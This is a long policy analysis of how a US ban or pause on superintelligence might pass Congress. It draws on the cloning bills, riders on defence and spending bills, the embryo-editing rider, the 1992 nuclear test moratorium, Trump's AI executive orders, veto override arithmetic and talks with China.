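Congress has tried before to ban a technology that almost nobody wanted to see used. After scientists announced the birth of Dolly the cloned sheep in 1997, members of both parties condemned the idea of cloning a human being. In July 2001 the House voted 265 to 162 for a permanent ban, with up to ten years in prison and fines of at least $1 million for those who cloned for profit. The Senate never voted on it. In December 2002 a company linked to a religious sect claimed, without evidence, to have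 produced the first cloned baby. Two months later the House passed a similar ban by 241 to 155, but the Senate did not pass that bill either. George W. Bush supported both bills. The United States still has no federal law that directly prohibits reproductive cloning.

The bills failed because they also covered research. Scientists can implant a cloned embryo in a womb to try to produce a baby, or destroy it after a few days to take stem cells for research. Sam Brownback, a Kansas Republican, led the senators who wanted to ban both uses. Dianne Feinstein, Edward Kennedy and Orrin Hatch backed a rival bill that would have banned only implantation. Neither side had 60 votes, and each could block the other.

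Supporters of the wider ban argued that once laboratories were full of cloned embryos, nobody could stop someone from implanting one. Backers of a pause on large models similarly fear that a company allowed to build ever more capable systems will cross into superintelligence before an inspector notices. Their opponents answer, as the researchers did about cloning, that the same technique could cure diseases.

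The comparison with cloning is weaker for narrow AI, such as a model that predicts the shapes of proteins. Many opponents of research cloning thought destroying embryos was wrong whatever the medical benefit. They considered a ban on implantation alone worse than no law because it would have required scientists to destroy the embryos they made. Hardly anyone thinks protein models are wrong in themselves, and most fall below the Sanders bill's threshold. The bill's sponsors can exempt them without compromising their beliefs.

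The cloning dispute more closely resembles the one over general-purpose models, which companies already sell and would have to keep enlarging to reach superintelligence. In the AI dispute, the sponsors want to pause work that their opponents want to continue. But cloning had a clear dividing line, the implanting of an embryo. AI training has no comparable step, so a Senate compromise that banned only superintelligence would be harder to write than Feinstein's bill was.

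A narrow AI ban might also be easier to agree on. For moral reasons, Brownback's side could not accept a narrow ban. Sanders and Casar would object to a narrow AI ban mainly for the practical reason that it might come too late, and Casar has already offered a "skinny bill" that covers only self-improving AI. A narrower text could win over some Democrats who dislike the pause, but it would still need at least four Republican votes.

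## Attaching a ban to defence and spending bills

A ban that could not get 60 votes in the Senate on its own might still become law as part of another bill. Congress has to pass a few bills every year, mainly the defence authorisation and the bills that fund the government. Members attach unrelated provisions, called riders, to these "must-pass" bills. Riders have stopped nuclear tests and kept edited human embryos out of American clinics. Both riders withheld something that only the federal government could provide, but companies that train AI models with their own money need very little from the government.

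### How riders become law

The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) sets military policy and spending limits for a fiscal year, while separate appropriations bills provide the money. The House and Senate Armed Services Committees each write a version, and their leaders then negotiate a final text with the party leaders. Members usually vote once on that text and cannot amend it, so a senator who objects to one clause has to vote against the whole bill to oppose it.

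The negotiators of defence and spending bills have great power over riders. By custom, if a rider concerns another committee's subject, they ask that committee's chair and senior minority member to approve it, and one refusal is often enough to keep it out. In the next Senate, a ban would probably need approval from both Cantwell and Cruz. Neither has endorsed one, and Cruz could refuse without casting a public vote.

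Congress can bypass the formal limits on what a rider may cover. House amendments must normally concern the same subject as the bill, and both chambers have rules against making policy in spending bills. But the House can waive its rules, and negotiators who skip a formal conference can add provisions that neither chamber passed.

The president has to accept or reject the whole bill, because the Supreme Court struck down the line-item veto in 1998. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Marketplace that Trump wants more defence spending and money for his war in Iran, so he would have to sign "almost anything that is part of that defense bill" (*The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*, 2026).

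In December 2020 Trump vetoed the defence bill, partly because it did not repeal the law that protects online platforms from lawsuits over their users' posts. Congress overrode him by 322 to 87 in the House and 81 to 13 in the Senate, the only override of his first term. A defence bill can therefore carry a rider past a veto, but only if the rest of the bill has enough support for an override.

### The defence bill for fiscal 2027

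The fiscal 2027 bill began with far less support. The House Armed Services Committee approved its version by 44 to 12 on 4 June, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*. On 14 July, Senate Democrats blocked debate on their chamber's version over Trump's military action in Iran and the bill's cost. The House passed its bill eight days later, by 216 to 212 according to Lee (2026) in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, or by 219 to 206 according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. Neither count is close to two-thirds.

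House Republicans also arranged to attach the SAVE America Act, a voter registration bill that had already stalled in the Senate. Such riders can cause the whole bill to fail, so leaders usually remove them before the final vote. Many Republicans would see a superintelligence ban as a similar risk.

Limits on chip exports have done much better. Members were already trying to add three of them in July (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On 29 October, the New York Times reported that American intelligence officials considered Alice Huang, a former executive at Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer, to be a Chinese intelligence asset. She had a close relationship with Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. Lau and colleagues report that he acknowledged an affair and resigned on 12 November, but returned 11 days later after Trump lobbied Nvidia's board.

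On 1 December he conceded under oath that some Nvidia chips had ended up in China. The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* adds that he denied breaking the law and said he had never believed Alice Huang was a spy. Two days later Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, approved adding the three chip measures to the defence bill. This was the last approval they needed, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

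| Measure | What it would do |
|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Block sales to China of chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell line, and stop Chinese firms from using such chips remotely |
| Chip Security Act | Require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad |
| MATCH Act | Negotiate limits on chipmaking tools with allies, then impose American controls on foreign toolmakers |

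Eastland reports that the OVERWATCH restrictions would last at least 18 months, whereas Lau and colleagues described the restrictions in the November draft as permanent. The negotiators had not released the final text by 4 December. They softened the MATCH Act so that toolmakers such as the Dutch company ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China, rather than being banned outright from doing so. In November, members also circulated wording from a fourth bill, the BLADE Act, but it is not among the three approved. Both chambers must still pass the package, and Trump must sign it.

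The same process gave the opposite result a year earlier. Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, had proposed the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American companies first claim on advanced chips. Nvidia led the lobbying against it with White House support, and negotiators dropped it. Banks told Huang at the December hearing that Nvidia had spent $5 million on the lobbying. After the scandal, Thune called new limits highly probable, and both Speaker Johnson and Jeffries supported adding them.

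The measures advanced partly because the scandal discredited their most effective opponent. The main prohibition also matches Trump's stated policy, since he has repeatedly said that China should not get Blackwell chips, and Republican leaders had a reason to settle the terms before Democrats take over in January. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI put the chance of at least a couple of the measures passing at up to 65% and expected Trump to get something in return. Their passage would therefore be weak evidence that Congress could force a superintelligence ban on him.

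The chip bills had been in circulation for months, so negotiators could adopt them with few changes within weeks of the scandal. If the ban's sponsors had a short text on superintelligence that the relevant committees had already examined, negotiators might be able to adopt it just as quickly after a serious AI accident.

The chip measures might leave more chips for American companies to buy, but they would help the ban's supporters answer the objection that a halt in the United States would let Chinese developers take the lead. Those developers would be less likely to do so if they could not get advanced chips.

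### What the defence bills do about frontier AI

The House's bill for fiscal 2027 would have the Pentagon track AI incidents and vulnerabilities in its own systems. It would also create a framework for deploying new models faster. Neither provision would restrict private developers.

The previous year's act requires a steering committee of senior officials to prepare the Pentagon for artificial general intelligence, as DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) describes. The committee must forecast how the technology will develop, propose policies for adopting it and reducing its risks, and assess what America's adversaries are doing.

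The committee's report to Congress is due on 31 January 2027, four weeks after the new Congress convenes. An official warning about loss of control would give the ban's sponsors evidence that defence-minded Republicans might trust. However, the committee has no staff or budget of its own and only has to meet once every three months (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, *The NDAA*, 2026). By 30 June there was no public sign that the Pentagon had set it up.

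Congress has also used these bills to exclude companies from government business. The defence authorization act for fiscal 2019 stopped agencies from buying equipment made by the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, and from contracting with firms that used it. A similar clause could bar federal contracts with any company that trained a model above a compute threshold. It would need no annual renewal, but companies that don't need government customers could ignore it. The Pentagon would object to losing its AI suppliers.

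### Why pre-emption failed as a rider

In late 2025, House Republican leaders, with Trump's support, tried to use the defence bill for fiscal 2026 to override state AI laws. The compromise text left the provision out after strong resistance from both parties, according to MeriTalk. The Senate had already rejected the idea by 99 to 1 in July.

In December 2024, Johnson and Schumer, leaders from opposing parties, worked on a package of AI measures for the year's last must-pass bills but did not reach a deal, Axios (2024) reports.

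Pre-emption failed despite support from the president, the House leadership and the largest technology companies, while the chip limits got through against the wishes of the industry's most valuable company. This was probably because leaders in both parties agreed on chips, whereas pre-emption divided Republicans and gave Democrats little reason to help. A ban on superintelligence looks more like pre-emption in this respect. Klobuchar's planned testing bill looks more like the chip bills because it interests senators in both parties, and it would make a more plausible rider.

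### Riders on spending bills

A spending rider forbids officials to use federal money for a stated purpose. It typically begins "None of the funds made available by this Act may be used to", followed by the forbidden activity. An official who knowingly spends the money anyway commits a crime. Most riders last one fiscal year, so they are not bans in the strict sense, but Congress tends to repeat them in the next year's bill. A stopgap law that extends existing funding usually extends the riders too.

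Riders can also block enforcement of a law without repealing it. Since December 2014, a rider has barred the Justice Department from using its money to interfere with state medical marijuana laws. A federal appeals court ruled in 2016 that the department therefore could not prosecute people who fully complied with those laws, although marijuana remained illegal under federal law. A later Congress could likewise cut off the money to enforce a superintelligence ban.

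The next spending bills could come early in the new Congress. None of the 12 annual bills had become law by 30 November, and funding runs out on 11 December, according to IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline*. CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown* said another stopgap looked inevitable. Rosa DeLauro, the senior Democrat on the House Appropriations Committee, prefers an extension until February, while the White House has suggested 31 March. Steptoe's *The Topline* (2026) reports that Patty Murray, DeLauro's Senate counterpart, wants all the bills to wait until 2027 so that the new majority has the most leverage.

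Democrats could therefore be negotiating riders by February or March, long before the next defence bill. If Trump vetoed a spending bill, he would risk shutting down part of the government. But the bill would still need 60 votes in the Senate, and many Democrats want to use their leverage to restrict the Iran war. They would have to use some of that leverage to get an AI rider instead.

### The embryo-editing rider

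Since December 2015 a rider has blocked the clinical use of human embryos with heritable genetic changes. The rider contains no general prohibition and no penalties. It relies on the rule that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must receive an application before anyone can test an unapproved drug or biological product on people. This rule covers edited embryos. A trial may normally begin 30 days after the FDA receives the application, unless the agency objects.

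The rider forbids the agency to spend money acknowledging any application that involves such an embryo. Under the rider, the application "shall be deemed to have not been received", so the 30 days never start. A doctor who implanted an edited embryo anyway would be breaking existing drug laws.

Congress has renewed the rider every year. A House subcommittee left it out in 2019, but the full Appropriations Committee put it back within weeks. The rider has survived in large part because no influential industry wants to sell edited embryos. President Obama's science adviser had also said, months before Congress adopted it, that nobody should use embryo editing clinically for the time being.

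The rider does not restrict laboratory work. In 2017 a team led by Shoukhrat Mitalipov in Oregon reported using gene editing in human embryos to correct a mutation that causes heart disease. The team did not use federal money or implant the embryos. An AI rider modelled on this one might stop a company from selling a superintelligence but not from building it.

### What a rider could reach when companies pay for the training

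No company needs a federal licence to train an AI model, so a rider could not stop training by barring officials from processing applications. A rider for fiscal 2028 could instead forbid the use of federal money to train, or help to train, any model above 10^26 operations. This would stop national laboratories, and universities that relied on federal grants, from training such models. A company could still train one with its own money in its own data centre. If it did any of the work under a federal contract, it could move that work to its own budget.

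A rider could also forbid officials to approve something the companies need. Some data centres need federal environmental permits, and the Department of Energy has offered land at its own sites for new ones. Withholding the permits and land would delay some projects, but developers could build on private land or rent space in existing data centres.

The embryo model would be far more powerful if Congress first created a federal licence. Under Khanna's plan, for example, a new agency would have to approve training. A later Congress could forbid the agency to spend money processing applications for the most advanced systems, so no company could lawfully train one. This would be simpler to pass than a new criminal law, because the penalties for unlicensed training would already exist. But the licence would first have to get past the Senate and the president.

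Congress could also use a spending bill to prohibit an activity directly, rather than only limit the use of federal money. In November 2025 the law that ended a government shutdown narrowed the legal definition of hemp, which outlawed many intoxicating products sold by private companies. The White House has since asked for changes in the next stopgap funding bill to protect some of these products. Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, said that pressing for another delay would "threaten the entire bill", according to CBS News. A superintelligence ban enacted this way would apply to private companies, but they could try to postpone it at each later funding deadline.

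### The nuclear test moratorium of 1992

A Democratic Congress imposed the 1992 halt to nuclear tests against the wishes of a Republican president. In June the House voted 237 to 167 to add a one-year halt to the defence authorisation bill. The provision that became law was instead part of the bill funding energy and water projects. Hatfield wrote it with the Democrats James Exon and George Mitchell. The Senate approved it 68 to 26 in August, and the House accepted it 224 to 151 in September.

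The law stopped all tests until July 1993. It then allowed up to 15 more by the end of September 1996, mainly to check the safety of existing weapons, and none after that unless another country tested. The drafters avoided the usual one-year limit by applying the restriction to money from "this Act or any other Act" for that or any other fiscal year.

George H. W. Bush objected to the restrictions but signed the bill on 2 October. The election was a month away, and the bill also contained $517 million for a particle accelerator being built in his home state of Texas, the Superconducting Super Collider, which Congress cancelled in autumn 1993. He could probably have sustained a veto, because the House had passed the bill with 26 votes fewer than the two-thirds needed to override one. Bill Clinton, who beat him, extended the moratorium in July 1993 and never used the 15 tests the law allowed.

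Cutting off funding worked because the government ran and paid for every test. It also helped that Hatfield, as the senior Republican on the Appropriations Committee, had influence over the text that no Republican supporter of an AI ban is known to have. The provision was mild enough to attract senators who wanted some testing to continue.

In 2027, as in 1992, Democrats will control Congress under a Republican president, and Trump may want defence money as much as Bush wanted the collider. But unlike Bush, Trump is not facing another election, and a funding ban would not stop AI companies from spending their own money. China has also made no commitment on superintelligence, whereas Moscow had already stopped nuclear testing before Congress restricted US tests.

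A sponsor could write a clause ending the American ban if China built a superintelligence, modelled on the 1992 clause that released the United States from its nuclear test ban if another country tested. That would partly answer the fear that the United States would be halting alone. However, the clause would be harder to apply to AI, because no instrument can reliably show from a distance what a data centre in China is training, whereas seismometers can detect all but the smallest underground nuclear explosions.

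## The president's AI policy and the veto

A must-pass bill can be politically harder to veto, but it still needs Trump's signature. He would almost certainly veto a standalone ban on superintelligence. Since January 2025 his administration has treated leadership in the most powerful AI as a national goal, and in September 2026 he told the United Nations that his government would "only encourage" superintelligence. His officials have been willing to restrict chip exports and take particular models off the market, but they have resisted laws that would bind companies or the government in advance.

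### Dominance as official policy

On his first day back in office, Trump revoked Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI safety. Three days later, on 23 January 2025, he signed Executive Order 14179 (Federal Register, 2025). The order made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", told agencies to undo anything they had done under Biden's order that stood in the way, and gave his advisers 180 days to write a plan.

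That plan was the White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025. Its introduction was signed by Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser; David Sacks, then his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency; and Marco Rubio, as national security adviser. They compared the contest over AI to the space race. Trump presented the plan at a summit in Washington, where he called competition with China "a fight that will define the 21st century", according to DIGIT.

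The plan's first section begins by saying that "America must have the most powerful AI systems in the world". A ban would limit how powerful those systems could become. The White House also wrote that AI was "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage", whether state or federal. The plan directed agencies to look for rules to repeal, to revisit the Federal Trade Commission's investigations, and to consider a state's AI laws when awarding money. The words "at this early stage" leave some room for stricter rules later, but nobody in the administration has proposed a date for them.

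The same document says the most powerful models may soon help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Under the plan, a testing centre in the Department of Commerce would evaluate these models in partnership with their developers. The plan goes further in biology. It would require institutions that receive federal research money to order synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen their customers, and it calls for enforcement "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". So the administration was willing to impose binding safety rules but objected to imposing them on AI developers.

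On 11 December 2025, after House Republicans failed to override state AI laws through the defence bill, Trump signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). A president cannot repeal state laws, so the order told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge them in court and the Department of Commerce to list the most onerous ones. States on the list would lose access to some of their remaining federal broadband money. A state that banned superintelligence would be an obvious target for both measures.

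The order also asked for draft legislation, and the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) followed on 20 March. *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), notes that earlier White House documents set out strategy, whereas the March framework explicitly called on Congress to act. The White House framework recommends that Congress "should not create any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI", which would rule out the department in the Sanders bill. On dangerous capabilities, it asks only that national security agencies have the technical skill to understand frontier models and that they make plans with the developers.

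The framework would also bar states from regulating AI development, on the grounds that it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security. Supporters of a ban could cite that passage, because if AI development is inherently interstate, Congress clearly has the constitutional power to regulate it, and any ban should be federal.

Owen Daniels, an analyst at the Georgetown centre, told the Associated Press that Democrats might do well to align their proposals with the March framework, although it would be hard to do so and still satisfy their voters. They could easily match its sections on protecting children and on electricity prices, but it contains nothing that a ban could align with.

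### Voluntary testing and the September accord

Trump came closest to regulating frontier models in the spring of 2026. He was due to sign an executive order on 21 May but postponed it, saying he disliked "certain aspects" of it. He reportedly changed his mind after calls from Sacks, who had by then left his post, and other technology leaders (Mitchell 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The draft would have given the government 90 days to examine a new model. The version Trump signed on 2 June gives it up to 30 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

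The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) sets out how Executive Order 14409 works. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their ability to attack computer systems. Developers may then give the government access to a covered model before releasing it to other trusted partners. Because the tests measure only cyber ability, the scheme would not cover a model that was mediocre at hacking but could design a dangerous biological virus.

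The section on these models ends with a statement that it does not authorize "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This shows what Trump wanted, but its legal effect is small because it governs only how officials may read that section. Congress could still pass a licensing law, and officials kept every power they had under other laws.

The same month, they used one of those powers, export controls, to restrict Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fortune (2026) reported in August that this effectively took both models off the market until the company had worked with the government on security. Trump's officials were therefore willing to stop a product they considered dangerous, although the voluntary order does not provide for this. A ban would remove their discretion over whether to do so.

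Scientific American's *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* describes the June order as a fundamental break with the earlier hands-off approach. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* is more cautious and describes the order as short of formal licensing. The companies' reaction suggests that the order placed little burden on them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all called it an important step, according to a June article in Fortune (2026), while Senator Mark Warner's reaction was mixed. Officials went over the finished testing framework with the leading companies in early August but declined to publish it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected on X to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

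The accord that Trump signed with company leaders in September is also voluntary. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Elon Musk of xAI, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia agreed mainly to have internal and external auditors assess safety. The Associated Press reports that the accord "opened the door to future regulation", but Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself. Under the accord, a company could release a model even after an auditor warned the company about it.

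The table compares the main parts of a ban with these positions.

| Part of a ban | Administration's position | Could Trump accept it? |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibition on superintelligence | America must have the most powerful AI | Very unlikely |
| Pause on the largest models | Remove barriers to development | Very unlikely |
| New federal department | No new rulemaking body for AI | Unlikely |
| Approval before release | Voluntary access for up to 30 days | Unlikely, though officials have held back particular models |
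| Independent audits | Voluntary, under the accord | Possibly |
| Limits on chip exports | Close loopholes and track chips | Likely, depending on the terms |
| Agreement with China | Talks, but no global body | Possibly |

### Trump's speech to the United Nations

On 22 September 2026, the day before Sanders introduced his bill, Trump addressed the UN General Assembly. Secretary-General António Guterres had just called for "responsible pacing of AI" and cited a new UN science report that found a slight but real chance of catastrophic and irreversible harm (Borenstein, 2026, *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*). Ahead of that week's meetings, the leaders of more than 20 countries, not including the United States or China, had urged binding safety measures.

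Trump rejected what he called a "globalist scheme" to control AI. "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in," he said, as quoted in Mint's *'Russia hoax'! Trump rejects 'globalist scheme' to control AI at UNGA speech*. He compared people who warn that AI could kill everyone with those who warned about global warming. The comparison makes a compromise harder because it implies that the danger is invented. A president who thought the danger was real but exaggerated could bargain over how strict a law should be.

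The president has left a little room for intervention. Mint reports that he earlier spoke of monitoring AI through the Department of Justice if necessary, and that Rubio wants the United States to keep its lead while still being able to step in. Either approach would leave the decision with the executive branch.

### What the name "super intelligence" does to a statute

Trump also announced in the speech that the government would stop using the term "artificial intelligence", because "artificial" made the technology sound fake. A week later he signed an order telling agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, which prints the full text, describes the order as an attempt to improve the technology's image and cites a Quinnipiac University poll in which 71% of respondents preferred stricter guardrails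 for AI.

The order cannot amend a statute, because only Congress can do that. It covers letters, websites, reports and other "non-statutory documents", and leaves existing regulations and contracts unchanged. The order defines "Super Intelligence" as whatever federal law already calls artificial intelligence. The legal definition, reproduced in CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. § 9401 (Definitions)*, covers machine-based systems that "make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments", so it includes spam filters.

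If Congress enacted the Sanders bill while the order was in force, a court would use the bill's definition of superintelligence, under which the spam filter would stay legal. The order's definition applies "except where otherwise provided by law".

The word "superintelligence" would cause trouble only if drafters left it undefined. A court would then look for its ordinary meaning, and a defendant could produce federal websites that use it for every kind of AI. Few judges would apply the ban to ordinary AI such as spam filters, but some might find the law too vague to support a prison sentence. The "skinny bill" that Casar has suggested would need a careful definition for this reason as well, if it mentioned superintelligence at all.

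The order could also make the term "Super Intelligence" confusing in federal law. It gave Kratsios 60 days, until 28 November, to send Trump proposed wording for a federal definition of the term, along with any changes needed in existing laws. If Congress adopted such a definition, the term could mean ordinary AI in one statute and a forbidden system in another. A ban's sponsor could avoid this by giving the forbidden systems a different name.

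The renaming may hurt the campaign for a ban more than the ban's legal text. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'* reports that the White House already uses the term for America.gov, a portal that answers questions about government services with Google's and xAI's models. Once the site allows passport renewals, someone who renews a passport there and then hears that Congress wants to ban superintelligence could reasonably think Congress wants to close the site, and opponents of the bill would have no reason to correct the mistake.

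### The argument that a ban would hand the lead to China

Trump's case against restrictions rests mostly on competition with China. In September he said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that the United States was ahead "by a lot", Roll Call reports. Supporters of light regulation make a similar case. R Street Institute's *White House AI Legislative Vision Stresses Need for a Pro-Innovation National Framework* describes an "AI Cold War" in which the United States needs a single national standard to compete.

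The argument against a ban is that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military and economic advantage, and that China is trying to build it or soon will be. On this view, an American law would stop American companies while Chinese ones continued, so a ban would decide the race in China's favour.

An act of Congress cannot stop a laboratory in Beijing. The main disagreement between Trump and Sanders is over who would control superintelligence. Trump assumes that whoever builds it will, while Sanders thinks nobody will. If Sanders is right, the first country to build it gains nothing and endangers everyone else. But an uncontrollable Chinese system would be just as dangerous to Americans as one built in California, so his argument does not settle what the United States should do, and he still needs China to stop.

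The argument is stronger against the Sanders bill's pause on models above 10^25 operations than against its permanent ban on superintelligence. The pause would affect competition with Chinese companies immediately, while the ban alone would let American companies keep competing in everything they sell now until someone came close to the limit.

If American developers were 12 months ahead and Congress stopped them for 18 months, Chinese developers working at their usual pace would be six months ahead when the pause ended. If a shortage of chips halved that pace, Chinese developers would make only nine months' progress, and the Americans would resume with a three-month lead. These figures are hypothetical, but they illustrate how chip controls could let the United States pause for a limited time without losing its lead. Under a permanent ban, the controls could only delay that loss.

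The administration already supports chip controls. The Action Plan called for using location features on advanced chips to keep them out of countries of concern, and for new controls on the components of chipmaking machines. If Trump signs the three chip measures that negotiators approved for the defence bill, he will weaken his best argument against a pause. Controls have limits, though, because smugglers have got restricted chips into China before and Chinese manufacturers will improve.

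A halt in the United States might also slow China directly. In the Action Plan, the White House complained of adversaries "free-riding on our innovation and investment". If Chinese developers depend heavily on copying American advances, a halt would leave them with fewer to copy. It is uncertain how much they depend on this, and a company only months behind could probably keep advancing on its own.

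### Talks with Beijing

The Sanders bill addresses China mainly through its clause on international agreements, though the domestic ban would take effect without one. In September Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, called for something more limited, an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards". Inspections would help a future ban more than a joint declaration would, because each government's main fear is that the other will cheat.

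Trump opposed global oversight of AI at the UN but has still dealt with Xi Jinping on the subject. Before the two met in Washington that week, their officials were discussing a channel for concerns about AI, according to Gulf News' *Trump at UN opposes global AI rules, calls them 'globalist scheme'*. On 25 September the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, Axios reported.

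Neither a channel nor a dialogue limits what either country may build. Guterres compared the present with the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union came to accept that they had to manage shared dangers. The closest match is probably the hotline between Washington and Moscow, agreed in 1963 after the Cuban missile crisis. It was useful in later crises, but the first treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear missiles came nine years later. Xi said in July that no single country should dominate AI and urged international cooperation. That suggests some interest in an agreement, but the country that is behind has an obvious reason to ask for one.

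### What an override would take

If every member votes and the whole Democratic caucus supports an override, it also needs about 17% of House Republicans (30 members) and 25% of Senate Republicans (11), which makes the Senate the harder chamber.

The number of Republican votes needed to override a veto rises quickly if some Democrats vote no. Fewer than half of House Democrats signed September's letter asking for a vote on AI safeguards, so some would surely oppose a ban. The table assumes the same share of Democrats votes no in each chamber.

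| Democrats voting no | House Republicans needed | Senate Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 (17%) | 11 (25%) |
| 1 in 20 | 43 (25%) | 14 (32%) |
| 1 in 10 | 56 (32%) | 17 (39%) |
| 1 in 5 | 82 (47%) | 22 (50%) |

Absences make an override slightly easier, because the Constitution requires two-thirds of those voting. If 20 House Republicans stayed away, 415 members would vote and the threshold would fall from 290 to 277. A united Democratic caucus would then need 17 Republicans instead of 30. Members who feared both Trump and voters worried about AI might prefer to miss the vote. Absences would also lower the override threshold in the Senate, though they don't lower the threshold for cloture.

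A vetoed bill goes back first to the chamber where it began, and if the override fails there, the other chamber never votes. Sponsors who expected a veto might do better to start in the House, where they could win the first override vote with a smaller share of Republicans and put pressure on senators.

### Trump's second-term vetoes

Trump issued the first two vetoes of his second term in late December 2025. One bill would have eased the repayment terms for a pipeline carrying clean water to towns in south-eastern Colorado. The other would have expanded land reserved for the Miccosukee tribe in Florida. Both had passed Congress with little or no opposition. On 8 January 2026 the House voted 248 to 177 to override the first veto and 236 to 188 to override the second, both well short of the required two-thirds.

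These votes show how strongly a veto affects Republicans. Many who had let the water bill pass without objection voted to sustain the veto, even though a Republican, Lauren Boebert of Colorado, had sponsored the bill. The 35 Republicans who voted to override were about a sixth of the Republicans voting. If Republicans win both Louisiana runoffs, they will have 175 seats in the new House. A sixth of those would be 29, one fewer than an override needs if every Democrat votes for it.

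That looks encouraging for the opposition in general, and Democrats will probably test it in 2027 on health care or the Iran war, but it is less encouraging for a ban. No industry lobbied against the water pipeline, and the president had no strategic doctrine at stake. Republicans who defied him on AI would also be defying some of the country's richest companies, and they could be accused of helping China. Congress has overridden only about 7% of regular vetoes since 1789.

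### Enforcement by an unwilling president

Even if Congress overrode a veto, Trump's appointees would be in charge of enforcing the law, and he has already declined to enforce a ban that Congress passed. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the 2024 law against TikTok's Chinese ownership in January 2025, two days before it took effect. Trump ordered the attorney general not to enforce it and repeatedly extended the delay. The app stayed available while he arranged a sale. Attorney General Pam Bondi wrote to companies such as Apple and Google that the government was giving up its claims against them.

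An AI company that relied on similar assurances to build a banned system would take a larger risk. The usual time limit for federal prosecutions is five years, so the next administration could charge executives in 2029 for a model they had trained in 2027. Investors and insurers would presumably take this risk into account. Trump could remove most of the criminal risk by pardoning the executives before he left office, although a pardon would not cover anything they did afterwards.

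### Movement since October

Republicans have shifted most clearly since October on chip exports. On AI models, the Associated Press reported in December that some Republicans had joined Democrats in proposals to slow development, while Trump and several of his allies still wanted to speed it up. The Republicans who have changed position mostly support tests, kill switches and liability.

Nat Purser, whose institute supports mandatory audits of frontier developers, told the Associated Press that she was more optimistic about federal regulation than a year earlier. She cited public engagement and new state laws, and saw "real dealmaking potential" in the next Congress. She gave no odds, and the deals she had in mind would regulate frontier AI rather than prohibit it.

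Trump's record suggests that company leaders could influence him more easily than Congress could. Their calls reportedly persuaded him to weaken the June order. By the autumn many of them said that governments could play a crucial role in supervising AI, but did not make clear how much oversight they would accept. He might agree to sign a law on audits if they jointly asked him to, but few of them have any commercial reason to ask for a ban.

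Trump would most plausibly come to support a ban through an agreement with Xi. He could present a joint limit on superintelligence as his own deal, and it would address his main objection. A treaty would need the votes of two-thirds of the senators present, about as many as a veto override. Trump could instead make an executive agreement and ask Congress for an ordinary law to carry it out, which would need only the usual majorities and 60 Senate votes for cloture. Republican senators would also find it much easier to vote for a ban that their president had negotiated.
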